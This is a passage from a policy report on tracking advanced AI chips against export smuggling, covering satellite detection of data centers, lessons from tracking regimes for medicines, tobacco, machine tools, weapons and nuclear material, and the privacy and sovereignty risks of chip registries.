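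Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI therefore compares several sources where it can. For each building at Abilene, estimates of total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

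Epoch AI reported that by late 2026 its database covered 99 sites, including two in the Malaysian state of Johor, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Coverage was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

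A secret cluster's chance of detection could be higher or lower than 46 percent. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and covers the United States best, so its researchers may never have looked for many of the missing data centers. But most of the sites they found belong to companies that announced them or applied for permits, and a smuggler would do neither.

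Even openly run sites can be poorly counted. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 data centers in China with a total capacity of over 24 GW, and noted that published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15.

### The chance of finding a secret cluster

Koopmanschap and Barten assess detection at four sizes, though they do not give probabilities:

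| H100-equivalents | Approximate IT power | If nobody hides the site | If someone hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Could escape detection |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to distinguish from other buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign from outside | No distinctive sign from outside |

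The 10 MW boundary comes largely from one test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. With so few small sites in the sample, a program that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four one time in 16. Intelligence agencies may also do better than a public program because they have better images and other sources.

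False positives are a serious problem when searching a whole country. Suppose a program checks a million large buildings, 100 of which are data centers above 10 MW, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will produce about 10,000 false leads. If analysts could then use utility records to rule out 95 percent of those, about 500 would remain, few enough to examine one by one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much total computing power China could hide if it agreed with the United States to monitor AI chips but began diverting some a year before the agreement. China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) accordingly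 describes 98.5 percent of existing chips as traceable, mostly because giant data centers are hard to hide and customer records cover the rest.

That estimate seems optimistic for what anyone can do today, since Epoch AI has traced only 78 percent of chips to an owning company. The AI Futures Project says that its team disagreed about the estimate and remains very uncertain. Even so, a small percentage could be a lot of hardware. The project's median was reportedly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. These would need about 660 MW at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, or 66 sites of 10 MW each.

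### Dispersed and underground sites

Dividing a cluster among many sites makes each site less visible. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw 140 MW, but if it were split evenly among 100 sites, each would draw only 1.4 MW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that legitimate companies may also spread training across several sites, because finding enough power in one place is difficult.

But dispersal creates other opportunities for detection. Each site needs staff, deliveries and repairs, and the computers have to exchange data over outside lines. If each of the 100 sites had an independent 3 percent chance of exposure in a year, the chance of at least one being exposed would be about 95 percent. MIRI, a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to advanced AI development, concludes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that an evader is highly unlikely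 to keep such an operation secret. The paper assumes worldwide cooperation under an agreement. Without that cooperation, investigators would have much less access to suppliers, network companies and witnesses.

An underground site hides the computers, but builders still have to remove earth and bring in power, and the heat still has to come out through vents or water. Sensors can also pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, though an operator could dampen the vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten regard such sensors as a way to confirm suspected sites rather than search for new ones, because someone has to place the sensors nearby.

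### Which chips, and whose

Finding a data center does not show that it contains AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Very dense cooling is a clue, but identifying the chips usually requires documents or knowledge of the owner. When Epoch AI has no hardware details, it infers the chips from what the company bought about three months before the site opened. This method is reasonable for Microsoft but can't be used for an unknown company with smuggled GPUs.

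The type of chip greatly affects the estimate of computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 MW of IT power for AI. At the Eagle Mountain site's ratio of 151,000 H100-equivalents to 133 MW, that would support about 325,000 H100-equivalents. The true figure is probably far lower, because Huawei's chips perform less computation per watt. Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has only about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. They based their hardware assumptions on Huawei documents describing servers for training and running large models.

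Images can't show who owns or uses the chips either. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips in Omaha but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. This is a large gap for export enforcement, because a building full of smuggled H200s would look the same from above and give off the same heat as one full of licensed H200s.

Purchasing records can sometimes reveal AI chips that satellites miss. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analyzed thousands of AI-related procurement documents published by the Chinese military over three years and concluded that the military was acquiring advanced American chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract for smart classrooms at Minzu University of China that included a facial recognition server with restricted chips. One server uses about as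 much power as a few electric ovens, so satellites would not have found it.

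## Tracking of medicines, tobacco, machine tools, weapons and nuclear material

Satellites can't follow a single server, so tracking one depends on records and on checks of the item itself. Governments and companies already do this for several other kinds of goods, and their experience is some of the best evidence of how a chip registry would work in practice. Five systems are especially relevant:

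| Goods | What identifies them | Who reports | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription medicines in the US | Bar code on each package | Each seller | Trading partners, and regulators when needed |
| Tobacco in the EU | Code on each packet | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | National authorities |
| Mazak machine tools | Movement detector in each machine | The owner, who needs a code to restart it | Mazak |
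| Sensitive US weapons | Serial number | The recipient's armed forces and US staff | US staff in the country |
| Nuclear material | Serial number or measured quantity | The state | International inspectors |

### Medicines

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires tracing of most prescription drugs down to the individual package. Each package has a bar code with a product number, serial number, lot and expiration date, according to Freyr's *DSCSA final compliance deadline for small dispensers*. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies pass on these data electronically with each sale. They keep the records themselves, so there is no central register of packages.

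The Drug Supply Chain Security Act gave the industry ten years to prepare for package-level tracing, but that was not enough. Tracing was due in November 2023, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delayed enforcement by a year and then gave small pharmacies until late 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement*. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* now extends that exemption to November 27, 2027, which gives companies with no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians 14 years in total.

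The FDA cited errors in the electronic data that companies exchange as one reason for the extra time. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) reports that smaller pharmacies have fewer resources to build or adopt the necessary systems. The FDA is now surveying them about this. The survey may show whether small pharmacies can comply, but it won't measure how many counterfeits the tracing has kept out.

AI chips also pass through many small firms, which would probably struggle with a registry for the same reasons. But exempting them would do more harm than exempting small pharmacies, because a small chip reseller may be the firm that sends GPUs to China, whereas a pharmacy is usually the last stop before the patient. A chip registry would need to be simple enough for a three-person dealer to use from the first day, perhaps through a web form instead of a new data system.

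A pharmacist has every reason to reject counterfeit medicine, but someone who knowingly buys a smuggled GPU is satisfied if it works. A GPU can also change owners several times over six years, whereas a patient uses up a package of pills within weeks.

### Tobacco

The EU system began with cigarettes and rolling tobacco in 2019 and has covered all tobacco products since May 2024. An approved organization issues a unique code for each packet, the manufacturer applies it, and distributors record the packet's movements until it leaves for the shop. The European Commission checks that the organizations that issue codes and store data are independent. The Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) describes this work as very resource-intensive.

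It is hard to tell whether the system has reduced illicit trade. Nearly one in ten cigarettes on the EU market in 2023 was smuggled or illegally made, according to Health Policy Watch's *EU is Failing to Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade and Rising Health Risks*. But the European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) concluded that there is no independent and reliable estimate of the illicit market. The auditors urged caution about an annual estimate by the accounting firm KPMG, which a tobacco manufacturer commissions, because several stakeholders had criticized it. Only four member states had official data of their own.

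The auditors found a large gap in what the system covers. EU law does not require anyone to trace raw tobacco or cigarette-making machines. Police and customs officers have discovered illegal factories in almost every member state, and no packet from these factories enters the tracing system legitimately. One factory in Belgium had four production lines running around the clock, with machines that could each make about a million cigarettes an hour. If each line had one such machine, the factory could have made about 96 million cigarettes a day. In less than five days, it could have made as many as the 427 million illicit cigarettes that the EU's anti-fraud office helped seize worldwide, according to the office's 2025 report.

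Authorities also don't share enough of what they learn. The auditors examined ten seizures in each of four countries and found cooperation with another member state in 14 of the 40, ranging from two to five per country. Romanian law allowed officials to auction seized machinery without an effective way to monitor what the buyers did with it.

ITSA, a trade body for the tax-stamp industry, criticizes the system for relying on the companies involved to report accurately. It also cites a KPMG finding that counterfeiters had put working QR codes on fake products. ITSA's members sell a competing form of security, but its point about QR codes is correct, because anyone can photograph a valid code and print it on another packet.

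AI chips are easier to track than cigarettes. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so a registry could record nearly every new one, whereas criminals can make cigarettes in a warehouse. A GPU with a device key can also answer a fresh challenge, which a printed code cannot do. Each chip is worth thousands of times as much as a packet of cigarettes, so a check costing several dollars is affordable.

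The main lesson of the tobacco system for chip tracking is that a government needs an independent estimate of smuggling from before tracking begins to judge whether tracking works. Existing estimates of chip smuggling are so uncertain that even a large drop could be hard to detect.

### Machine tools

A machine tool cuts metal into precise shapes. Many countries control exports of the best ones because they can make parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. As with chips, a lawful buyer can resell a machine to someone the manufacturer has never heard of.

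In 2007 the Japanese manufacturer Yamazaki Mazak began installing a relocation detector in every new machine, according to IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007). Moving the machine trips the detector, and the machine will not restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. This applies even to innocent moves.

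The detector gives owners a reason to contact Mazak, because a locked machine tool is unusable. By contrast, a GPU still works after its owner unplugs it from the network. Mazak took a commercial risk by using the detector, and its US president acknowledged that some customers might be reluctant to buy.

The lock still depends on what Mazak can find out before it sends the code. If Mazak relies on the owner's word, a smuggler can give the old address. A reader's comment on Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes a stricter version, in which a satellite receiver must confirm the new location before the code works. RPX's patent entry *Numerical Control Device* describes a controller that infers the region from the machine's internet address, which would be much easier to spoof.

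A relocation sensor also can't detect a false export declaration. In 2008 Japanese authorities raided Horkos, a manufacturer suspected of declaring controlled machines as a lower grade that needed no license, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Japnese Bust Export Violator* (2008). Such a machine would not trigger the sensor if it stayed where the exporter had sent it.

The trade press announced Mazak's detectors without giving any results, such as how many illegal moves they had stopped or how often someone had bypassed them, so they are weak evidence that locks stop smuggling. They are good evidence that customers will tolerate a lock, since Mazak is still a major manufacturer.

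The administrative work would be manageable for chips. If owners moved 5 percent of a million GPUs each year, in servers of eight, they would need restart codes for 6,250 servers, or about 25 per working day. Placing the sensor is harder. A machine tool is one large object, but a smuggler can take the GPU modules out of a server and leave the sensor behind. A lock inside the GPU would solve this, but it would have to detect movement without power or require a new location check at every start. A faulty lock could also stop a job running on thousands of GPUs, whereas a faulty detector on a machine tool stops one machine.

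### Exported weapons

The US Defense Department applies "enhanced end-use monitoring" to some of the weapons it sends abroad, including Stinger and Javelin missiles and night-vision devices. US staff or the recipient's forces must check each item's serial number within 90 days and then once a year. US staff normally do this in person, but too few of them were in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to Federal Times' *Unknowns about Ukraine gear accountability revealed in watchdog report* (2024).

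The department's inspector general, DoD OIG (2024), found that as of June 2, 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of these weapons in Ukraine, or 59 percent. Task & Purpose pointed out that the auditors had not examined whether anyone had diverted the weapons, so the finding did not mean that they were missing.

Within a year, the share of items that were overdue fell to 12 percent, worth $200 million, even though the total value of the items had grown to $2.61 billion. The DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) attributes this mainly to improved exchange of records. The US military services began sending serial numbers to the central database before shipment, and Ukrainian forces sent quarterly inventories, which the rules allowed them to take with bar code scanners. US staff then compared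 the inventories with the database and found serial numbers in each that were missing from the other.

Some of the improvement came from accounting for weapons that no longer existed. Of the items still overdue in April 2024, 67 percent had arrived in 2022, and 91 percent of those had never been inventoried in Ukraine. The auditors thought that Ukrainian forces had probably fired many of them. When Ukraine reported a missile as used, lost or destroyed, US staff marked it inactive, so it no longer counted as overdue. But 421 items that Ukraine had reported this way later turned up in its stocks.

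The worst gap was in the records of weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine with US permission. The database had no inventory data for 30 percent of them. The State Department approved the transfers, but it had no agreement with the Defense Department to notify the offices that tracked the weapons. Even within the Defense Department, officials responsible for one type of missile still did not know, five months after the rule changed, that they had to report serial numbers before shipping.

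Weapons are probably the closest precedent for chips in value. The auditors put a night-vision device at $16,115 and a Stinger missile at $48,882, so a $30,000 GPU falls between them. Custody records for both weapons and chips are also most likely to fail at a resale or transfer. If the US government can lose track of 30 percent of the transfers it approved, it should expect to lose track of a larger share of sales by private resellers who don't need its approval for each one.

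Chips are easier to check than weapons in other ways. A GPU can sign a message from its rack, so nobody has to scan it in person, as they would a weapon in a war zone. A data center that reports hundreds of dead GPUs can also be asked to produce them, whereas an army can plausibly say that it fired a missing missile. But Ukraine had a strong reason to improve its records because it wanted more weapons. A neocloud waiting for its next delivery has a similar reason to keep good records, but a shell company that plans to disappear does not.

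### Nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), are the most thorough of the five systems. A state declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Inspectors check the design, verify the stocks, take samples, and install seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits, according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit.

The agency can count reactor fuel assemblies, which have serial numbers, much as an auditor would count GPUs. It has to measure powders and liquids. For each period, inspectors calculate

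*U* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*,

where *B* is the opening stock, *R* is what the plant received or produced, *S* is what it shipped or discarded, and *E* is the closing stock. *U* is the "material unaccounted for". It should be zero, but measurement errors mean that it almost never is.

Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the standard error of *U* is 1 percent of that, or 80 kg. If inspectors want false alarms in only 5 percent of years, they have to tolerate a *U* of up to 1.64 × 80 ≈ 131 kg. They would then have a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 263 kg. The IAEA considers 8 kg the approximate amount at which it can't rule out a bomb, so the annual balance alone could miss material for dozens of bombs. This is why the agency also uses cameras, seals and more frequent balances.

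Discrepancies in nuclear material accounts can take years to explain. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered about 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. It later attributed most of the difference to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of the plutonium in the spent fuel, which left about 59 kg unexplained.

Counting chips involves no such measurement error. If *U* is 1, either one GPU is missing or the records contain a mistake, and serial numbers would show which GPU to look for.

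A team of inspectors as large as the IAEA's could probably cover the largest AI data centers, but not every small company that owns a few servers. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It has a core group of about 275 inspectors for this work, and they verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, according to the agency. In an earlier year, 3,011 field verifications took 13,612 days, or about four and a half days each, and the agency had 1,563 cameras connected to nuclear facilities, according to IAEA figures.

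Seals and cameras would be less useful in a data center. They work best where nothing should move, such as a pool of spent fuel. An operator with 10,000 GPUs might replace one almost every week, so someone would have to break and replace the seals regularly.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel in place. But Iraq was also working on uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings that the inspectors did not visit, some of them at Tuwaitha. The scale of the program became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

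To expose the program, the IAEA needed access to other buildings and information from outside the accounting system about where to look, rather than more frequent counts of the declared fuel. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access in states that accept it. The agency has now drawn its "broader conclusion", which also covers the absence of undeclared material, for 75 states. It is still evaluating 63 others with the protocol in force, according to a 2026 EU statement to the agency's board (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service).

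Such evaluations can take decades. The IAEA has concluded that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear program until the early 2000s and that some of the work used undeclared material. More than 20 years later, the agency could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards.

Iran also shows that checks on declared nuclear material can fall behind schedule when a state stops cooperating. Before the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026). That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg the agency treats as a significant quantity. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one such quantity within a month, and by July 30, 2025 it considered its check of the stock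 overdue (IAEA, 2025).

The IAEA (2026) reported that in February 2026 Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran had let inspectors into nearly all the undamaged facilities at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. But The Korea Times (2026) reported that in early June they still could not return to the bombed sites, and that Iran had not told them what had happened to the enriched uranium. The gap in verification had reached almost a year, against a goal of one month.

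Iraq's secret program is comparable to an undeclared data center, and Iran's missing uranium is comparable to a registered cluster whose owner has cut the connection. The IAEA has the advantage of dealing with governments, most of which want to be found compliant and can't dissolve themselves as a shell company can. Inspectors can also identify nuclear material by its radiation without anyone's cooperation, whereas a switched-off GPU looks much like a good replica.

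### Conditions for a successful system

None of the five systems is a complete success, but nuclear accounting works well for declared material in cooperative states, and weapons monitoring in Ukraine improved quickly. Both compare at least two sources of information about the same items. The IAEA takes its own measurements to check a state's declaration, and US staff checked Ukraine's inventories against serial numbers that the US military services had sent in advance. Nvidia and its competitors should therefore register each chip before it leaves for its first buyer, so that the owner's reports can be checked against a separate record.

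Someone also has to be responsible for reporting every transfer. The Defense Department's auditors recommended that a single body notify both the office transferring a weapon and the one receiving it, and that the transferring office then report the delivery. The same rule would suit a chip registry.

For tracking to work, holders must lose something if they stop reporting. Mazak's customers lose the use of a machine, and Ukraine risked its standing with its main weapons supplier. Most chip owners can keep using a GPU without reporting to anyone, so for now the strongest available penalty is to withhold the next shipment.

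Reliable records also require a separate search for items that were never recorded. Iraq's secret buildings and Europe's illegal cigarette factories were missing from the records that inspectors were checking. For chips, governments would have to use purchase records, informants and satellite images to look for the millions sold before a registry opens.

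## Privacy, sovereignty and misuse of tracking data

A registry complete enough to expose a missing GPU would also show which companies and governments own AI chips and where they keep them. Competitors, hackers and foreign intelligence agencies would find this information useful. Buyers outside the United States also worry that an American official might one day be able to switch off a chip that reports its location.

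### What the data reveals

The number of chips a company has is a good guide to what it can train. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a competitor learned that a company had 20,000 H100s and assumed that they ran at 40 percent of that speed, it could estimate the company's capacity over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) as

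20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

New registry entries each month would show how fast the company was growing, perhaps before it had told its investors. Repeated location checks would also show when its chips were online. If 500 GPUs in one building stopped responding for two hours every Sunday night, an observer could infer when the operator did its maintenance.

Even if the law exempts government sites from reporting their chips, governments would find it hard to hide secret computing, because export and registration records together would show how many chips are unreported. If exporters have shipped 5,000 GPUs to a country and companies there have registered 4,200, the other 800 might be in a ministry or a military laboratory.

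Data on how a chip is used is more sensitive than data on where it is. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, supports the bill of that name and notes that power use could reveal when a company trains its models. The advocacy group considers sharing a rough location a mild intrusion, since chip companies already collect such usage data from customers. The comparison is fair, but customers might accept sending data to a supplier for maintenance and still object to sending it to a government.

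### Who could obtain it

| Design | Who gets the data first | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia and the customer | Inventory, condition, use and estimated location |
| Landmark servers | Whoever runs them | Network address, rough location and periods of silence |
| Chip registry at BIS | The US government | Owner and declared site of each chip |
| On-site inspection | The inspector | Rack maps, photographs and staff names |
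| Chip that measures its own distance | Whoever requests the check | Whether the chip is in an allowed area |

Even if a landmark can measure only a chip's rough location, the network address often identifies the operator, and a registry would contain the street address.

The US government may obtain location data that companies collect. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, companies would hold the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That assurance is weaker now because the June 2026 version of the bill would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and user. Huang also told senators that Nvidia was committed to sharing information with the US government. Foreign customers should probably assume that the US government can learn whatever Nvidia knows.

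### Location, use and remote shutdown

A chip could report its location, report what it is doing, or shut down on someone else's command. Critics and defenders of tracking often treat these functions as one, although they need different mechanisms. To report its location, a chip only has to sign a nonce quickly. To report what it is doing, it would need counters that measure its work (called metering) or software that examines the workload. Remote shutdown would require hardware or firmware that prevents the chip from computing without permission.

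A chip can be designed to shut down without receiving a command. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* mentions offline licensing, which, like an execution lease, could stop a chip when its permission ran out. The manufacturer could truthfully say it had no remote access to the chip, but the owner would still depend on the license issuer for permission to use it.

Location checks, metering and licensing could all use the same device key and firmware updates. An owner who accepts a location check therefore has to trust that a later update will not add the other two.

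### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, a few weeks after the US lifted its restriction on the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the notice in English. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and statements by US experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature, but it did not identify a specific flaw in the H20.

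The summons of Nvidia was not itself a penalty, and Geopolitechs thought a company could be fined at most 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The greater threat was a formal cybersecurity review. China opened one into Micron, an American memory-chip maker, on March 31, 2023, and ruled 51 days later that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, called the summons of Nvidia consistent with international practice, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

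Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and later argued against hidden controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company said a kill switch would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It compared a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also rejected the analogy with phones that owners can locate or wipe remotely, saying those features are optional and users control them.

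A flaw in a kill switch could let an attacker stop thousands of GPUs at once, which is a strong argument against building one. That argument mostly doesn't apply to location checks, because they don't need a kill switch. Nvidia's distinction between hardware controls and optional software has become awkward for the company now that it plans to require overseas neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence software.

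The Chinese regulator's concern about tracking had some basis. Like other Hopper GPUs, the H20 has a device key, so Nvidia could probably develop a location check for it. But the check would work only if the owner's server passed on the messages, so it would not be a hidden control. The regulator's notice contained no technical evidence that Nvidia could shut down an H20.

### Later responses in China and Malaysia

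Chinese officials have since criticized US chip policy more broadly. On November 12, 2026, when reporters asked about H200s at a Chinese university, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of overstretching national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). The day after Huang's Senate testimony, Beijing again objected to treating technology as a security issue, according to Jawa Pos' *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan* (2026).

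Beijing also restricts imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. Fear of hidden controls may be one reason, but protecting Chinese chipmakers may matter just as much.

In November 2026, Malaysia was considering a law that would make applicants for new data centers disclose the operators, locations and number of GPUs, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On December 1, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States which companies were importing advanced Nvidia chips. He said the authorities could not enforce the new US rules properly without customer records, according to The News International's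 *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate, since its data center industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But a foreign government may know more than Malaysia's own government about companies in the country. Sharing the tracking data with Malaysia would address this problem better than collecting less data.

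### Security holes

A location check needs a communication path between the chip and an outside server, and an attacker could look for flaws in the code that handles the messages. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that features that "call home" could allow surveillance or sabotage. Tech Policy Press says that tracking might do more to expose sensitive locations than to protect them.

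CSIS and Nvidia draw a parallel with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. It gave officials a way to read users' messages, and security researchers soon found serious flaws in it. But a timed reply contains no information about what a GPU is computing, so the comparison is weak on spying. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that location checks could use the attestation features that cloud companies already rely on.

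New firmware can contain ordinary bugs, and the same firmware may run on millions of GPUs. The database is probably the bigger risk, because stealing one file would be easier than attacking chips in hundreds of data centers. There is little evidence either way, because few chips undergo location checks today.

### Foreign control

A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries depend on American chips has to consider what a future US government might do with a list of those chips. CSIS draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from purchases, partly because they worried about US control through the aircraft's software. Rising costs were another reason, so the example is only partial evidence that worries about US control deter buyers. But Washington would be unlikely to accept a Chinese registry of the chips in American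 data centers, and other governments can reasonably object to a US registry of theirs.

Supporters can reply that a location check cannot stop a chip and that the owner can refuse to answer it. The US government also has more powerful tools, such as denying export licenses. Some customers want proof of location for their own reasons, and the geofencing system that Krishnan and colleagues describe is meant for computing that must stay in a particular place.

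These replies would not apply to chips with execution leases, which could leave a foreign data center idle if an American server did not renew their permission to run.

### Expansion of purpose

Once a reporting system exists, a government can expand its functions. IAPS, which advocates tracking, suggested in its 2024 report that regulators might later remotely lock chips or throttle some of their capabilities if they were operating improperly or in restricted locations. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department study stronger mechanisms every year for several years, and Foster's planned bill would require a license to operate an advanced GPU.

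Nvidia's own conditions have already expanded beyond where chips are located to who a cloud company's customers are. Besides making Fleet Intelligence mandatory for overseas neoclouds, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the bill only doesn't require them. A better technical reply is that a system that only times signatures cannot measure a chip's work. Adding that ability would require new code, which outside experts could notice if they were able to inspect it. Even so, this objection has the best evidence of the four, and Congress could answer much of it by prohibiting remote shutdown and any other use of the location data.

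### Lost sales

Rivals could win sales without offering better chips if customers will pay for neutrality. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if buyers come to see American chips as tools of US regulation. It says European and Asian firms had a similar opportunity in the 1990s, when they sold alternatives to the Clipper chip. If US companies exported a million GPUs a year at $30,000 each, losing even 1 percent of those sales would cost $300 million, or 24 times the highest estimate for running the landmark servers.

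Transformer notes that the threat is limited while Chinese competitors remain far behind in quality and scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, the US government would have to restrict exports more broadly, which would also drive customers away.

Some evidence for that argument comes from Malaysia. Banking executives there said about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The article appeared when the industry was expecting new US controls, and before Nvidia extended its software requirement to all overseas neoclouds. Investors seem to have worried more about whether chips would arrive than about whether Nvidia would track them.

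### Designs that reveal less

The simplest protection is to give BIS only a yes-or-no answer on whether a chip has been verified as outside the restricted countries. For a GPU in Johor, BIS would learn almost nothing from a "yes" that is not already in the export license. However, BIS would not notice if the GPU moved to another permitted country, such as Thailand.

If the landmarks were local, the host country could run the servers and keep the detailed measurements. This would suit Malaysia, which already wants better records. But a government that wanted the chips could falsify the results, so BIS would probably still want chips to reply quickly to at least one landmark outside that government's control. That landmark's operator would also get some of the data.

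Short retention limits what a hacker or a later government can obtain. The operator could delete detailed timings after 30 days and keep only the results. But investigators often learn of a scheme long after the chips have gone, and if they later discovered that a landmark was run dishonestly, they could no longer recheck its measurements. US export rules already require companies to keep transaction records for five years. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full records of failed checks for five years and delete the detailed timings from the rest.

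An independent operator could run the landmarks and report only unexplained failures to BIS. This would keep routine data away from both Nvidia and the government, but following up a lead would take longer. The operator's location also matters, because US courts could order an American operator to hand over all its data.

Making code open source weakens enforcement the least. Attackers as well as customers can read public code, such as that of Nvidia's monitoring agent, but a well-designed check depends on a secret key rather than secret code. Fingerprinting is a partial exception, since Tee and Happel suggest keeping some test programs secret. Customers still can't learn from the agent's code what the GPU's own firmware does.

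### Records that open only on request

A cryptographic commitment lets an owner fix a record now and reveal it later. Let *m* be the record, for example a chip's identifier, its site and a landmark's signed result. The owner chooses a secret random number *r* and sends BIS

*c* = *H*(*m* ‖ *r*),

where *H* is a hash function. BIS can't work out *m* from *c*. If it later challenges the record, the owner reveals *m* and *r*, and BIS checks that they produce the same *c*. The owner can't feasibly find a different record that does. The random number matters because there are few plausible records. If BIS knew that a chip was in one of 10,000 data centers and could guess the rest of the record, it could hash all 10,000 possibilities almost instantly and see which one matched.

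An owner with 100,000 GPUs can send BIS a single 32-byte value instead of 100,000 commitments. To compute it, the owner hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. Changing any record would change that value. To open one record, the owner reveals *m*, *r* and the 17 other hashes (544 bytes in total) that BIS needs to recalculate the final value.

BIS could then open the records of 299 chips chosen at random. If 1 percent of all records were false, this would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, while 99.7 percent of the records stayed private. BIS should treat an owner's refusal to open a record as a failed check, since otherwise the owner could claim to have lost the random number.

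A commitment proves that the owner has not changed a record, but not that the record was true to begin with, so BIS would still have to inspect the 299 chips or time their replies. BIS would also lose the ability to search the data for patterns, such as one customer having far more chips that don't reply than the rest. That is probably too much for BIS to give up with a new neocloud in a high-risk country, but it may be worth giving up for wider cooperation from a company whose chips have passed inspections for years.

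## Chip inventories as a basis for international agreements

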